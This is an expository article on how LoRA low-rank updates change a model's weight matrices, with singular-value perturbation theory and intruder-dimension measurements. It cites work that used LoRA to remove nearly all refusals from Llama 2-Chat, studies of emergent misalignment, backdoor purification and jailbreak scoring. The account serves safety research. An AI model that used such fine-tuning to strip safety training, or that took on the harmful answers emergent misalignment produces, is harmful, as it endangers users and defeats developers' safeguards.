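# Low-rank weight updates and the limits they place on changes in a model's feature directions

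## Weight matrices, feature directions and low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a compact correction to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed the method in *LoRA* (2021) because retraining and storing all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 for each new task was too expensive. The correction has low rank, which roughly means that it can act along only a few directions in each of the model's weight matrices.

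Developers now routinely use LoRA for safety alignment, according to *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026). Others use it to customise models that have already had safety training. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSULoRA* that even a small amount of unsafe data can weaken the model's safety behaviour during this customisation. It therefore matters whether an update's low rank limits how much it can change a model's internals, and so how far safety training can strengthen safety behaviour or later fine-tuning can weaken it.

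*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes using LoRA to remove nearly all refusals from Meta's chat model. For at least some models, this contradicts the argument that LoRA can neither install nor remove much safety behaviour. That argument has three premises: a low-rank update changes few directions, changing few directions changes the model little, and safety behaviour is spread over so many directions that such an update cannot reach most of it. Lermen and his colleagues hoped that future techniques might guarantee robustness against LoRA "up to a certain rank". If the three premises were true, they would provide something close to that guarantee without any new technique. It remains open which premise is false and whether a weaker form of the argument holds.

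### Singular values, norms and rank

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes that list through many layers. A weight matrix W maps one list to another by h_out = W h_in, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Because nonlinear steps come between the matrices, no single matrix describes the whole model, and a theorem about one matrix may not apply to the model's behaviour.

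The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input lies along the unit vector v, multiplies that amount by σ, and outputs the result along the unit vector u. The v vectors are the matrix's input singular directions and the u vectors are its output singular directions. The vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another. The σ values are the matrix's singular values, which are never negative and by convention run from largest to smallest. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this decomposition to attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head reads along an input direction and writes along the paired output direction, with a strength given by the singular value.

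The 2 by 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) sends the input (1, 0) to (0, 3) and the input (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its singular directions happen to be the coordinate axes.

- The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here 2. If the 1 became a 0, the rank would drop to 1 and the matrix would ignore the second input number entirely.
- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. No input vector of length one comes out longer than that.
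- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √10, or about 3.16. Squaring and adding all the entries gives the same answer.
- The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, here 10/9, or about 1.11.

Stable rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank and, unlike ordinary rank, varies continuously with the matrix, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) explains. If the 1 in the example shrinks to 0.001, the rank is still 2, but the stable rank falls almost exactly to 1 because the matrix has, for practical purposes, one direction left. The distinction is useful for real networks. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the weight matrices of well-trained networks nearly always kept full rank while their stable rank shrank.

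A low-rank update can still make a large change, because rank counts directions while norms measure size. It follows from the definition of stable rank that the spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. *MSign* (2026) uses this relation to study unstable training. The 4096 by 4096 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, has a Frobenius norm of 64, a spectral norm of 1 and a stable rank of 4096. A rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm stretches its single input direction by a factor of 64. For a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank therefore means that the matrix acts more strongly along its top direction.

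### The LoRA update

LoRA replaces the weight matrix W with

W + (α/r)BA.

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The developer chooses a small rank r, and the constant α scales the correction. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and the model begins fine-tuning unchanged. Training then adjusts only A and B, while W stays frozen.

A maps each input to r numbers, and B maps those to an output vector, which the model scales by α/r and adds to the output of W. Because the correction depends on the input only through those r numbers, the weight update ΔW = (α/r)BA can never have rank above r, however long training runs.

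A matrix with 4096 rows and 4096 columns has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning may change each of them independently. At r = 16, B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and A has the same number, so a low-rank update trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. For an m by n matrix, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) gives the general count as mr + rn for LoRA and mn for full fine-tuning. The paper also found that the two methods change the weights in different ways.

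LoRA trains only 0.78% as many numbers as W contains, but the product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, and adding it generally changes every entry of W. These changes are not independent, because every row of the update is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A. The rank limit applies to each matrix separately. In one GPT-3 experiment, Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of 96 layers at rank 4, which allows up to 768 pairs of input and output directions across the model.

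Hu and colleagues hypothesised that such a constrained update can work because the weight changes a model needs for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank", and their results on GPT-3 fit this. When they adapted the same two matrices in each layer, accuracy on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MultiNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 91.3% and 91.4%. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI. They did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a different language from the one used in pre-training.

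LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models also reports the size of the updates, and in one attention matrix in the 48th layer, the lower-rank update was larger. W had a Frobenius norm of 61.95, while the update had a norm of 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64. Since a matrix of rank r cannot have a stable rank above r, the rank-4 update must have stretched at least one direction by a factor of at least 6.91/√4, or about 3.5. For the rank-64 update, the corresponding minimum is about 0.45. Part of the difference may come from the factor α/r, which shrinks as r grows if α stays the same. Restricted to the directions that the rank-4 update used, W had a norm of only 0.32, so the update amplified those directions roughly 21 times. This is one matrix in one model, but it shows that low rank does not by itself keep an update small.

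### Two meanings of "direction"

So far "direction" has meant a singular direction of a weight matrix, which anyone can compute from the weights alone. In research on what models represent, a feature direction is a direction in the space of a layer's activations along which some property of the input varies, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers have to run the model on inputs to find one. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an activation vector has components of varying size along thousands of such directions at once.

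The idea that models encode features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, transformer language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute and therefore not very informative, so Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. They illustrate the need for this with a small model that learned to play the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, identified whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers probed the same model for "my stone"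 and "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature that a probe can read and a feature that the model uses. A probe that detects harmfulness shows only that the information is present. For refusal, it matters whether the model uses that information, and showing this requires changing the activations along the feature's direction and checking whether the output changes to match.

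A theorem about singular directions does not automatically apply to feature directions. For example, raising the weaker singular value of the earlier matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) from 1 to 9 is a rank-one update that leaves both pairs of singular directions unchanged. But the input (1, 1), which the old matrix sent to (1, 3), now goes to (9, 3), a turn of 53 degrees. If a feature lay along that input, its image in the next layer would turn by the same angle, and comparing singular directions before and after the update would not reveal it. Singular directions are also perpendicular and cannot outnumber the dimensions of the space, whereas features can, in which case they cannot all be perpendicular.

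Linking a weight matrix's singular directions to a model's feature directions takes a further argument. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer one for the matrix an attention head uses to compare tokens. They built an artificial model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained a head to attend whenever one chosen feature appeared in the first token and another in the second. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value, and the two singular directions paired with that value pointed along the two chosen features. They proved that in this setting the match is exact if the features are spread evenly over the space, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

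Nobody knows a real model's true features beforehand, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment, which is that a few singular directions should account for most of a head's attention to a given token. In the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one to four directions were typically enough, and this concentration disappeared when they rotated the singular directions at random. The evidence is indirect and concerns one type of matrix. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so bounding the leading singular directions may not bound feature movement.

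### Safety training and how researchers measure it

According to Lermen and colleagues, the most common form of safety training uses human or AI feedback to tell unsafe outputs from safe ones, then reinforcement learning to make the safe ones more likely. Researchers most often test the trained model for refusal. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Before any tampering, the largest Llama 2-Chat model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions that Lermen and colleagues asked it, or 95%.

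The attack success rate looks at the same behaviour from the other side. It is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the model complied:

attack success rate = (1/n) Σ J(request, response),

where n is the number of requests and J is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The term comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering. When the thing under test is a change to the weights, plain harmful requests will do: *RAS* (2026) compares versions of a model by taking one answer to each request and averaging the judge's labels.

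Attack success and refusal add up to 100% only if every answer that is not a refusal counts as compliance, and judges differ on this. The judge in *RAS* gives a 0 to a response that is relevant but doesn't directly help with the request. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as compliance, while an on-topic answer without usable specifics counts as refusal. The paper also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, which is useful because a model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero.

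*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect a refusal: searching for stock phrases, running a trained classifier, and asking a general language model to judge. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested phrase matching on 200 responses labelled by human annotators. It agreed with them 77.5% of the time and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the model had declined indirectly. A judge trained for the purpose agreed 90% of the time. Missed refusals inflate the attack success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models and got a mean success rate of 68.3% from phrase matching, 20.0% from a classifier and 26.8% from a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

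The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as a success if any of several answers passes the judge. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of compliance, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, though the model has not changed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judges measure those quantities validly. They discuss prompts rather than fine-tuning, but their reasoning applies to both. Comparing one model before and after fine-tuning, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts, is more reliable than comparing success rates from different papers. They also note that most jailbreak studies equate refusal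 with safety, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

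## What linear algebra guarantees about a low-rank update

The first premise of the argument is that a low-rank update changes few directions. This is true of the input directions that the update reads and the output directions that it writes to, but not of the weight matrix's singular directions, since even a rank-one update can move all of them. Low rank doesn't limit how far they move, which depends on the size of the update and the spacing of the matrix's singular values.

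### What rank alone fixes

A rank-16 LoRA update to a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W has the form ΔW = BA, where A turns each input into 16 numbers. The inputs that A sends to zero (its null space) therefore fill at least 4,096 − 16 = 4,080 dimensions. For any input x in that space, (W + ΔW)x = Wx, however large the update is. Every change to the output is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B, so the changes lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions.

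Both facts constrain a fine-tuned model less than they seem to. A real activation vector rarely lies entirely in the null space. If its direction were random relative to A, its component in A's 16-dimensional row space would have about a sixteenth of the vector's length, and the update can amplify that component by any factor. Both facts also compare the old and new matrices on the same input, but in a fine-tuned model the earlier layers have usually been updated too, so the input to this matrix has already changed.

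Rank also constrains the singular values. Write σᵢ(M) for the ith largest singular value of a matrix M. If ΔW has rank at most r, then

σᵢ₊ᵣ(W) ≤ σᵢ(W + ΔW) ≤ σᵢ₋ᵣ(W)

wherever those positions exist. Mathematicians call this interlacing: each new singular value lies between the old ones r places below and r places above it.

*Singular Value Inequalities* (Higham, 2021) describes singular values in a way that gives a short proof of the left half. Each i-dimensional space of inputs has a smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector in it, and σᵢ is the largest of these factors over all such spaces. W stretches every vector in the span of its top i + r input directions by at least σᵢ₊ᵣ(W). Since ΔW has rank at most r, it sends a subspace of this span with at least i dimensions to zero. On that subspace, W + ΔW acts exactly as W does, so it stretches every vector there by at least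 σᵢ₊ᵣ(W), and its ith singular value is at least that large. Exchanging the roles of W and W + ΔW proves the right half.

For a rank-16 update, interlacing means that the 17th singular value of the new matrix cannot exceed the largest singular value of the old one. At most 16 singular values can therefore exceed the old maximum, but those 16 can be arbitrarily large. Chu and Chu (2004) proved in *Singular Value Reassignment with Low Rank Matrices* that rank places no other restriction on the singular values. For any list of target values that satisfies the interlacing inequalities for rank r, some update of rank at most r produces exactly that list.

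Interlacing constrains the singular values but not the singular directions. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) from the earlier example stretches the input (1, 0) by 3 and the input (0, 1) by 1. Adding the rank-one matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−3, 3) gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). Its singular values are still 3 and 1, but its strongest input direction is now (0, 1), perpendicular to the old one.

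This update has the same effect as swapping the two input numbers before applying W, and a swap is a kind of reflection. Reflecting the inputs along any unit vector w changes W by a matrix of rank one. The reflection preserves every singular value of W and moves every input singular direction that is not perpendicular to w. A single rank-one update can therefore move all 4096 input singular directions of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, though a reflection moves most of them only slightly.

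### What rank leaves open

Rank does not determine the update's size. In the GPT-3 matrix that Hu and colleagues examined, the rank-4 update was larger than the rank-64 one. Rank also does not determine which directions the update uses, although the directions learned in training are not random.

Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at first, so the first step of gradient descent changes only B. It moves B along −GAᵀ, where G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The update's input directions therefore start out random, while its output directions depend on the training data from the first step.

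In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked these directions while fine-tuning eight Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with rank-16 LoRA. When B started at zero, the update's output directions generally turned further than its input directions. When A started at zero and B at random values, the input directions turned further.

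At small learning rates, reinforcement learning turned the update's directions much faster than supervised fine-tuning did. Liu and colleagues changed one component at a time and traced the difference to a single step, in which their reinforcement learning method subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each answer's reward.

Liu and colleagues also describe earlier work on a variant of LoRA that starts the update in W's weakest singular directions to preserve the model's existing knowledge. The update could still drift towards the strongest directions during training. None of this work concerns safety, but it gives no reason to expect an update to avoid the directions on which a behaviour depends. If a behaviour depends on a single direction, a rank-one update can act on that direction.

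### How size and gap limit rotation

Limits on rotation come from the update's size. The simplest theorem of this kind is Weyl's inequality, which Higham gives for singular values as

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of the update. Interlacing limits how many places a singular value can move in the ranking, and Weyl's inequality limits the distance.

The classic result on directions is Davis and Kahan's 1970 theorem. It applies to symmetric matrices, which have perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) that they only stretch, shrink or flip, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. A few lines of algebra show that an update's rotation of an eigenvector is limited by the ratio of the update's norm, a measure of its size, to the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the others.

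Suppose W and ΔW are both symmetric. Let v̂ be the top eigenvector of W + ΔW, with eigenvalue λ̂, and let vⱼ be any eigenvector of W other than its top one, with eigenvalue λⱼ. By definition (W + ΔW)v̂ = λ̂v̂. Multiplying both sides by vⱼᵀ and rearranging gives

vⱼᵀv̂ = vⱼᵀΔWv̂ / (λ̂ − λⱼ).

The left side is the amount of the old direction vⱼ that has entered the new top direction. It grows with the strength of the link that the update makes between the two directions, and shrinks as their eigenvalues move apart. Squaring these amounts and adding them up over all j gives sin²θ, where θ is the angle by which the top direction has turned. Hence

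sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / δ,

where δ is the distance from λ̂ to the nearest of the λⱼ.

This δ is inconvenient because it mixes the old spectrum with the new one. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs only the spectral gap of the original matrix:

sin θ ≤ 2‖ΔW‖ / gap.

*Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (2022) derives a bound of this form from the original theorem and Weyl's inequality. An eigenvalue can move by at most ‖ΔW‖, so δ is at least gap − ‖ΔW‖. If ‖ΔW‖ is less than half the gap, δ is more than half the gap, which gives the factor of 2. If ‖ΔW‖ is more than half the gap, the right side of the bound exceeds 1, and the bound rules nothing out because a sine is never greater than 1.

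The half-gap limit cannot be raised in general. Yu and colleagues give a family of examples, the simplest of which starts from diag(3, 1), with a gap of 2. A rank-two update of spectral norm 1.01, barely more than half the gap, changes this matrix to diag(1.99, 2) and turns the top direction by 90 degrees. A rank-one update can do the same if it is slightly larger than the whole gap. For example, subtracting 2.01 from the first entry leaves diag(0.99, 1).

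Weight matrices are not symmetric and often not square. Wedin's theorem of 1972 covers them and limits the rotation on the input and output sides together. It applies to the subspace that the leading k singular directions span, and θ is then the largest angle between the old subspace and the new one. In the form that *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) gives,

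sin θ ≤ max(‖ΔWV̂‖, ‖ÛᵀΔW‖) / δ, with δ = σₖ(W + ΔW) − σₖ₊₁(W) > 0.

Here V̂ and Û hold the leading k input and output directions of the new matrix. Neither norm in the numerator can exceed ‖ΔW‖. Applying Weyl's inequality to δ again gives a bound that anyone can compute from the original spectrum and the size of the update:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ(W) − σₖ₊₁(W) − ‖ΔW‖).

This formula does not depend on the rank of ΔW, so updates of rank 1 and rank 4096 with the same spectral norm get the same bound.

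Low rank does help in one respect, by tightening the bound on the total rotation of many directions. Yu and colleagues bound the square root of the summed squared sines for k directions. Their numerator contains the smaller of √k‖ΔW‖ and the Frobenius norm of ΔW, and for an update of rank r the Frobenius norm is at most √r‖ΔW‖. For 256 leading directions and a fixed spectral norm, the bound for a rank-16 update is therefore four times as tight as the general one. For symmetric matrices, though, even this tighter bound excludes nothing once the update's spectral norm exceeds twice the gap.

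### The same update at a wide and a narrow gap

A two-by-two example shows how much the effect of an update depends on the gap. Let v = (1, 1)/√2. The rank-one update 0.1·vvᵀ has spectral norm 0.1 and adds 0.05 to every entry of a matrix. We add it separately to diag(1, 0.5) and diag(1, 0.95), which both have top direction (1, 0) before the update.

| | diag(1, 0.5) | diag(1, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
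| Gap before the update | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Singular values after the update | 1.055 and 0.545 | 1.081 and 0.969 |
| Rotation of the top direction | 5.7° | 31.7° |
| Sine of that angle | 0.099 | 0.526 |
| Wedin bound on the sine, from the original gap | 0.25 | none |

With the wide gap, the bound is 0.1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25, which allows a rotation of up to 14.5 degrees, about two and a half times the true one. With the narrow gap, the update is twice as large as the gap, so the denominator is negative and the theorem gives no limit. Using the original δ would give a bound of 0.76 for the narrow gap, but this requires the new singular values, and someone who had those could just as easily compute the rotation itself.

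The singular values are much more stable than the directions. By Weyl's inequality, each can move by at most 0.1, and none moves by more than 0.081. The whole map is equally stable in both cases, since the update shifts the output for any input of length one by at most 0.1.

### Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal size

At equal Frobenius norm, a low rank can loosen the theorems' limits on rotation, contrary to the argument that it makes LoRA gentle. Suppose a LoRA update and a full fine-tuning update both have a Frobenius norm of 1. If the LoRA update has rank 16, its spectral norm is at least 1/√16 = 0.25. Full fine-tuning can spread the same norm over many more directions. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports roughly 385 directions for full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. An even spread over 385 directions would give a spectral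 norm of about 0.05. The theorems would then allow the LoRA update at least about five times as much rotation, or give no bound for it while still bounding the full fine-tuning update.

In a rank-16 update, the largest singular value must be at least 0.25 of the Frobenius norm. In trained LoRA updates it tends to be well above that minimum, because they do not use their 16 directions equally. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) measured rank-16 updates to 196 matrices in a small Qwen model and found that the largest singular value averaged 0.718 of the Frobenius norm. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model, reports a more extreme case. The largest weight change from reinforcement learning could have had a rank of up to 32, but 89.2% of its squared Frobenius norm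 lay in one direction.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at equal norm could be unfair to LoRA if its updates are smaller to begin with. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives a reason to expect smaller updates. It treats a LoRA update as an approximation to the best rank-k version of the full fine-tuning update, which keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. This truncation reduces the Frobenius norm but keeps the largest singular value, so the spectral norm and the bound on rotation are the same as for the full update. When Xie and Alanwar matched the two methods on task performance, however, the LoRA updates had comparable energy (squared Frobenius norm) in far fewer directions.

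### The bound fails on real weight matrices

Whether Wedin's theorem is useful for LoRA depends on the gaps in real models. To test this, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters (sets of LoRA matrices) at ranks 16 and 256 on seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each adapted matrix, they checked whether the update's spectral norm was less than half the gap below the leading singular values. They decided before the runs that any claim about limited rotation would require at least 30% of layers to meet this condition. None of the 9,840 layer scans met it.

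Nearly two thirds of those scans come from one model, OLMoE, which has 64 small expert networks in each layer. This hardly matters when the overall count is zero, because the other six models also scored zero. The training recipe is a more serious limitation, because Xie and Alanwar trained every adapter for 1,000 steps with α set to twice the rank, and a much weaker fine-tune might pass the test.

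If W has 4,096 singular values between zero and its spectral norm, the gaps between them average about 0.024% of that norm. To stay below half the average gap, an update would need a spectral norm roughly 8,000 times smaller than that of W. Gaps near the top of a spectrum can be much wider than the average, but in these models they were still too narrow.

The singular directions may have turned only a little even when the test fails, because Wedin's theorem bounds the worst case and a real update may be placed quite differently. In the narrow-gap example, adding 0.1 along (1, 0) instead of along v changes diag(1, 0.95) to diag(1.1, 0.95). The gap and the size of the update are the same as before, so the theorem still gives no limit, but the top direction does not turn.

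Small rotations also occur in trained models. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) compared the leading 16-dimensional singular subspaces of eight matrices in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after several kinds of update. For two kinds that rotate singular directions, the largest angles between the old and new subspaces were between 0 and 2.4 degrees. This shows only that updates as large as those from real training can leave the leading subspaces almost in place, since these were not LoRA updates.

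A large rotation also would not by itself show that the matrix behaves differently. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximations Do Not Need* (2018) separates the problem of approximating a matrix from that of approximating its dominant subspace. Only the second requires a gap between singular values. When two singular values are nearly equal, the matrix stretches the two directions by almost the same amount, and a small change to the matrix can turn one towards the other. That is why the top direction in the narrow-gap example could turn by 31.7 degrees while the outputs barely changed.

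The worst-case theorems therefore do not settle whether LoRA leaves a model's leading singular directions in place. Xie and Alanwar replaced these theorems with a probabilistic law that predicts when an update will create a new dominant direction.

### Recovering what training added from the update itself

The same mathematics works much better on ΔW than on W. Suppose a weight update consists of a signal of rank k plus noise N. The signal's singular values after the kth are zero, so its gap is σₖ, the strength of its weakest component. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026), a statistical paper about networks, gives a form of Wedin's theorem for this case, in which the sine of the angle between the true and recovered subspaces is at most 2‖N‖/σₖ. This bound does not depend on the closely spaced singular values of W.

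*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) relies on this kind of recovery. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The paper's method requires finding the directions that harmless fine-tuning would use. The paper treats the average gradient as a stable mean plus noise and applies Wedin's theorem to the mean. The noise must be smaller than the gap in the mean's spectrum, but the overall size of the weight update doesn't matter, because rescaling the update multiplies the noise and the gap equally. In the paper's experiments, the leading directions settled within two gradient steps.

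Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used ΔW to find traits that a model had picked up by accident. Their main case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They assume that every training example pushes the weights in two ways:

- The unwanted trait pushes along the same pair of input and output directions each time, with average strength a.
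- The task itself has many parts, so its average push, of Frobenius norm m, spreads about evenly over some number q of directions.

The remaining variation between examples averages out as the dataset grows. Let u and v be the trait's true output and input directions, and let u₁ and v₁ be the leading singular directions of ΔW. With a large dataset, their theorem reduces to

|u₁ᵀu| · |v₁ᵀv| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√q).

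A value of 1 would mean perfect recovery. If the task's push is a quarter as strong as the trait's and spreads over 25 directions, the right side is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. If the task's push were confined to one direction, the right side would be 0.5. The trait is therefore easiest to find when it is strong and simple, and the task is varied.

The result also extends to traits that occupy k directions. Let σₖ be the strength of the trait's weakest component, and let ε be the size of everything else in the update divided by σₖ. The sine of the recovery error is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is Wedin's bound with σₖ as the gap.

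The condition can hold in practice. In the model that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the largest singular value of the update was on average 2.3 times the second largest, and in the clearest case it was 7 times as large. Under the theorem's assumptions, the second singular value divided by the first is at most ε/(1 − ε), so the bound on the error can be no tighter than about 26 degrees for a ratio of 2.3 and about 8 degrees for a ratio of 7. The true error may be smaller than these bounds.

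Their better evidence comes from a second training run. They computed the leading pair of singular directions for each updated matrix, discarded the fine-tuned model, and trained again while removing that component from every gradient. For a 32-billion-parameter coding model, ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code had produced misaligned answers to 59.1% of general prompts, or 4.0% after excluding incoherent answers. After the second run, both figures were zero. The model still wrote vulnerable code on 92.3% of test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that it didn't need the leading directions for the coding task.

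The results were less complete in the other two experiments. On bad medical advice, the misalignment rate among coherent answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. Fine-tuning on financial posts from mostly right-leaning Reddit users had raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics by 0.137, and the method reduced that increase to 0.061. Either the leading directions held only part of the political trait, or the model relearned some of it along other directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose all three datasets because the method's assumptions plausibly held for them, so a weaker trait or a simpler task could be much harder to recover.

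## How LoRA and full fine-tuning change weight matrices differently

Measurements can show whether LoRA moves the leading singular directions of a real model, which the rotation theorems do not settle. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often adds new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, to the strongest ones in a weight matrix, while full fine-tuning almost never does. When they shrank the intruder dimensions, the models recovered some of the general ability they had lost in fine-tuning. Yet after a single round of training, LoRA usually makes a model forget less than full fine-tuning does.

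### Counting intruder dimensions

Let x₁, x₂, … be the singular vectors of the original matrix W, and let y be a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix. Then y is an intruder dimension if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε,

where cos is the cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) and ε is a cutoff. Shuttleworth and colleagues write the condition without the absolute value, which *Beyond LoRA* (2026) includes in its version. The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary: flipping both u and v leaves the piece σuvᵀ unchanged. Without it, a direction that had not moved at all could have a cosine of −1 and count as an intruder.

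The counting algorithm computes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. It takes the k output directions of the new matrix with the largest singular values and compares each with every output direction of the old matrix. It counts the directions whose best match is below ε, then adds the counts for all the weight matrices to get the model's total.

The total depends on both ε and k. At ε = 0.5, a direction must be more than 60 degrees away from every old one to count as an intruder. In the earlier narrow-gap example, the top direction turned by 31.7 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.85, so it would count at ε = 0.9 but not at 0.5.

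The algorithm checks only the k strongest directions. The main experiments use k = 10, and at that setting LoRA had more intruders than full fine-tuning over a wide range of cutoffs. LoRA usually still had more when Shuttleworth and colleagues included weaker directions. The exception was LLaMA2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on code, where the two methods produced similar numbers of intruders across the whole matrix.

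### Intruders are new mixtures of old directions

Despite its name, an intruder can lie within the space spanned by the original singular vectors. Suppose those vectors are the axes of a 4,096-dimensional space, and take the vector whose entries all equal 1/64. Its length is 1, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. Its cosine with every axis is 1/64, or about 0.016, so it counts as an intruder at any reasonable cutoff. But it is also the sum of all the axes, each multiplied by 1/64.

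Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that the largest cosine in n dimensions can't be lower than 1/√n. In two dimensions that minimum is 0.71, so no direction could be an intruder at ε = 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a largest cosine of only about 0.06.

The output directions of a square weight matrix with no zero singular values span the whole output space, so any intruder must be a mixture of them. At ε = 0.5, it must mix at least five, because its squared cosines with them add up to 1 and each is below 0.25. The update makes the matrix write strongly along this particular mixture. But if a matrix has more outputs than inputs, its original outputs fill only part of the space, and an update can write outside that part.

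*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) proposes a definition that separates these cases better. It keeps only the leading old directions that together hold a chosen share of W's squared Frobenius norm. A vector is an intruder if almost none of its squared length lies in the span of those directions. If there were 2,000 such directions, the equal-entries vector would have 2,000/4,096, or 49%, of its squared length in their span, so it would not be an intruder.

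Wang and his colleagues also object that cosines can change without any change in the model's behaviour. Reordering a layer's hidden units, with a matching change in the next layer, alters the singular vectors but leaves every output the same. The criticism of the definition is fair, but it probably matters little for these experiments. Reordering the units would have moved the leading directions, and they stayed close to their old positions after full fine-tuning.

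An intruder dimension shows that one matrix now gives a large weight to a combination of directions that it did not weight heavily before. It is not evidence of a feature that the model previously could not represent.

### Which settings produce intruders

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 model for classifying text, on six tasks at ranks from 1 to 64. For LLaMA2-7B, they used models that other researchers had trained on code and mathematics. With k = 10, LLaMA2-7B had intruders at ranks up to at least 256, and RoBERTa consistently had them at ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even at cutoffs of 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2048 LoRA model trained on mathematics also had none, and its results closely resembled those of full fine-tuning.

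Intruders form gradually. As training proceeds, their singular values grow and move towards the top of the spectrum, and their directions keep changing. At rank 8, more training data produced more intruders up to a limit, and the count was nearly the same across five random seeds.

Several settings other than rank also affect the count:

- **Learning rate.** Higher learning rates produced more intruders in rank-8 RoBERTa models, though test accuracy after five epochs (passes through the data) was similar.
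- **The scaling constant α.** With α fixed at 8 instead of set to twice the rank, even very high ranks produced intruders. The updates also used fewer directions. At rank 768, the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions an update really uses, stayed below 100. With α at twice the rank it was above 100, and for full fine-tuning it was above 400.
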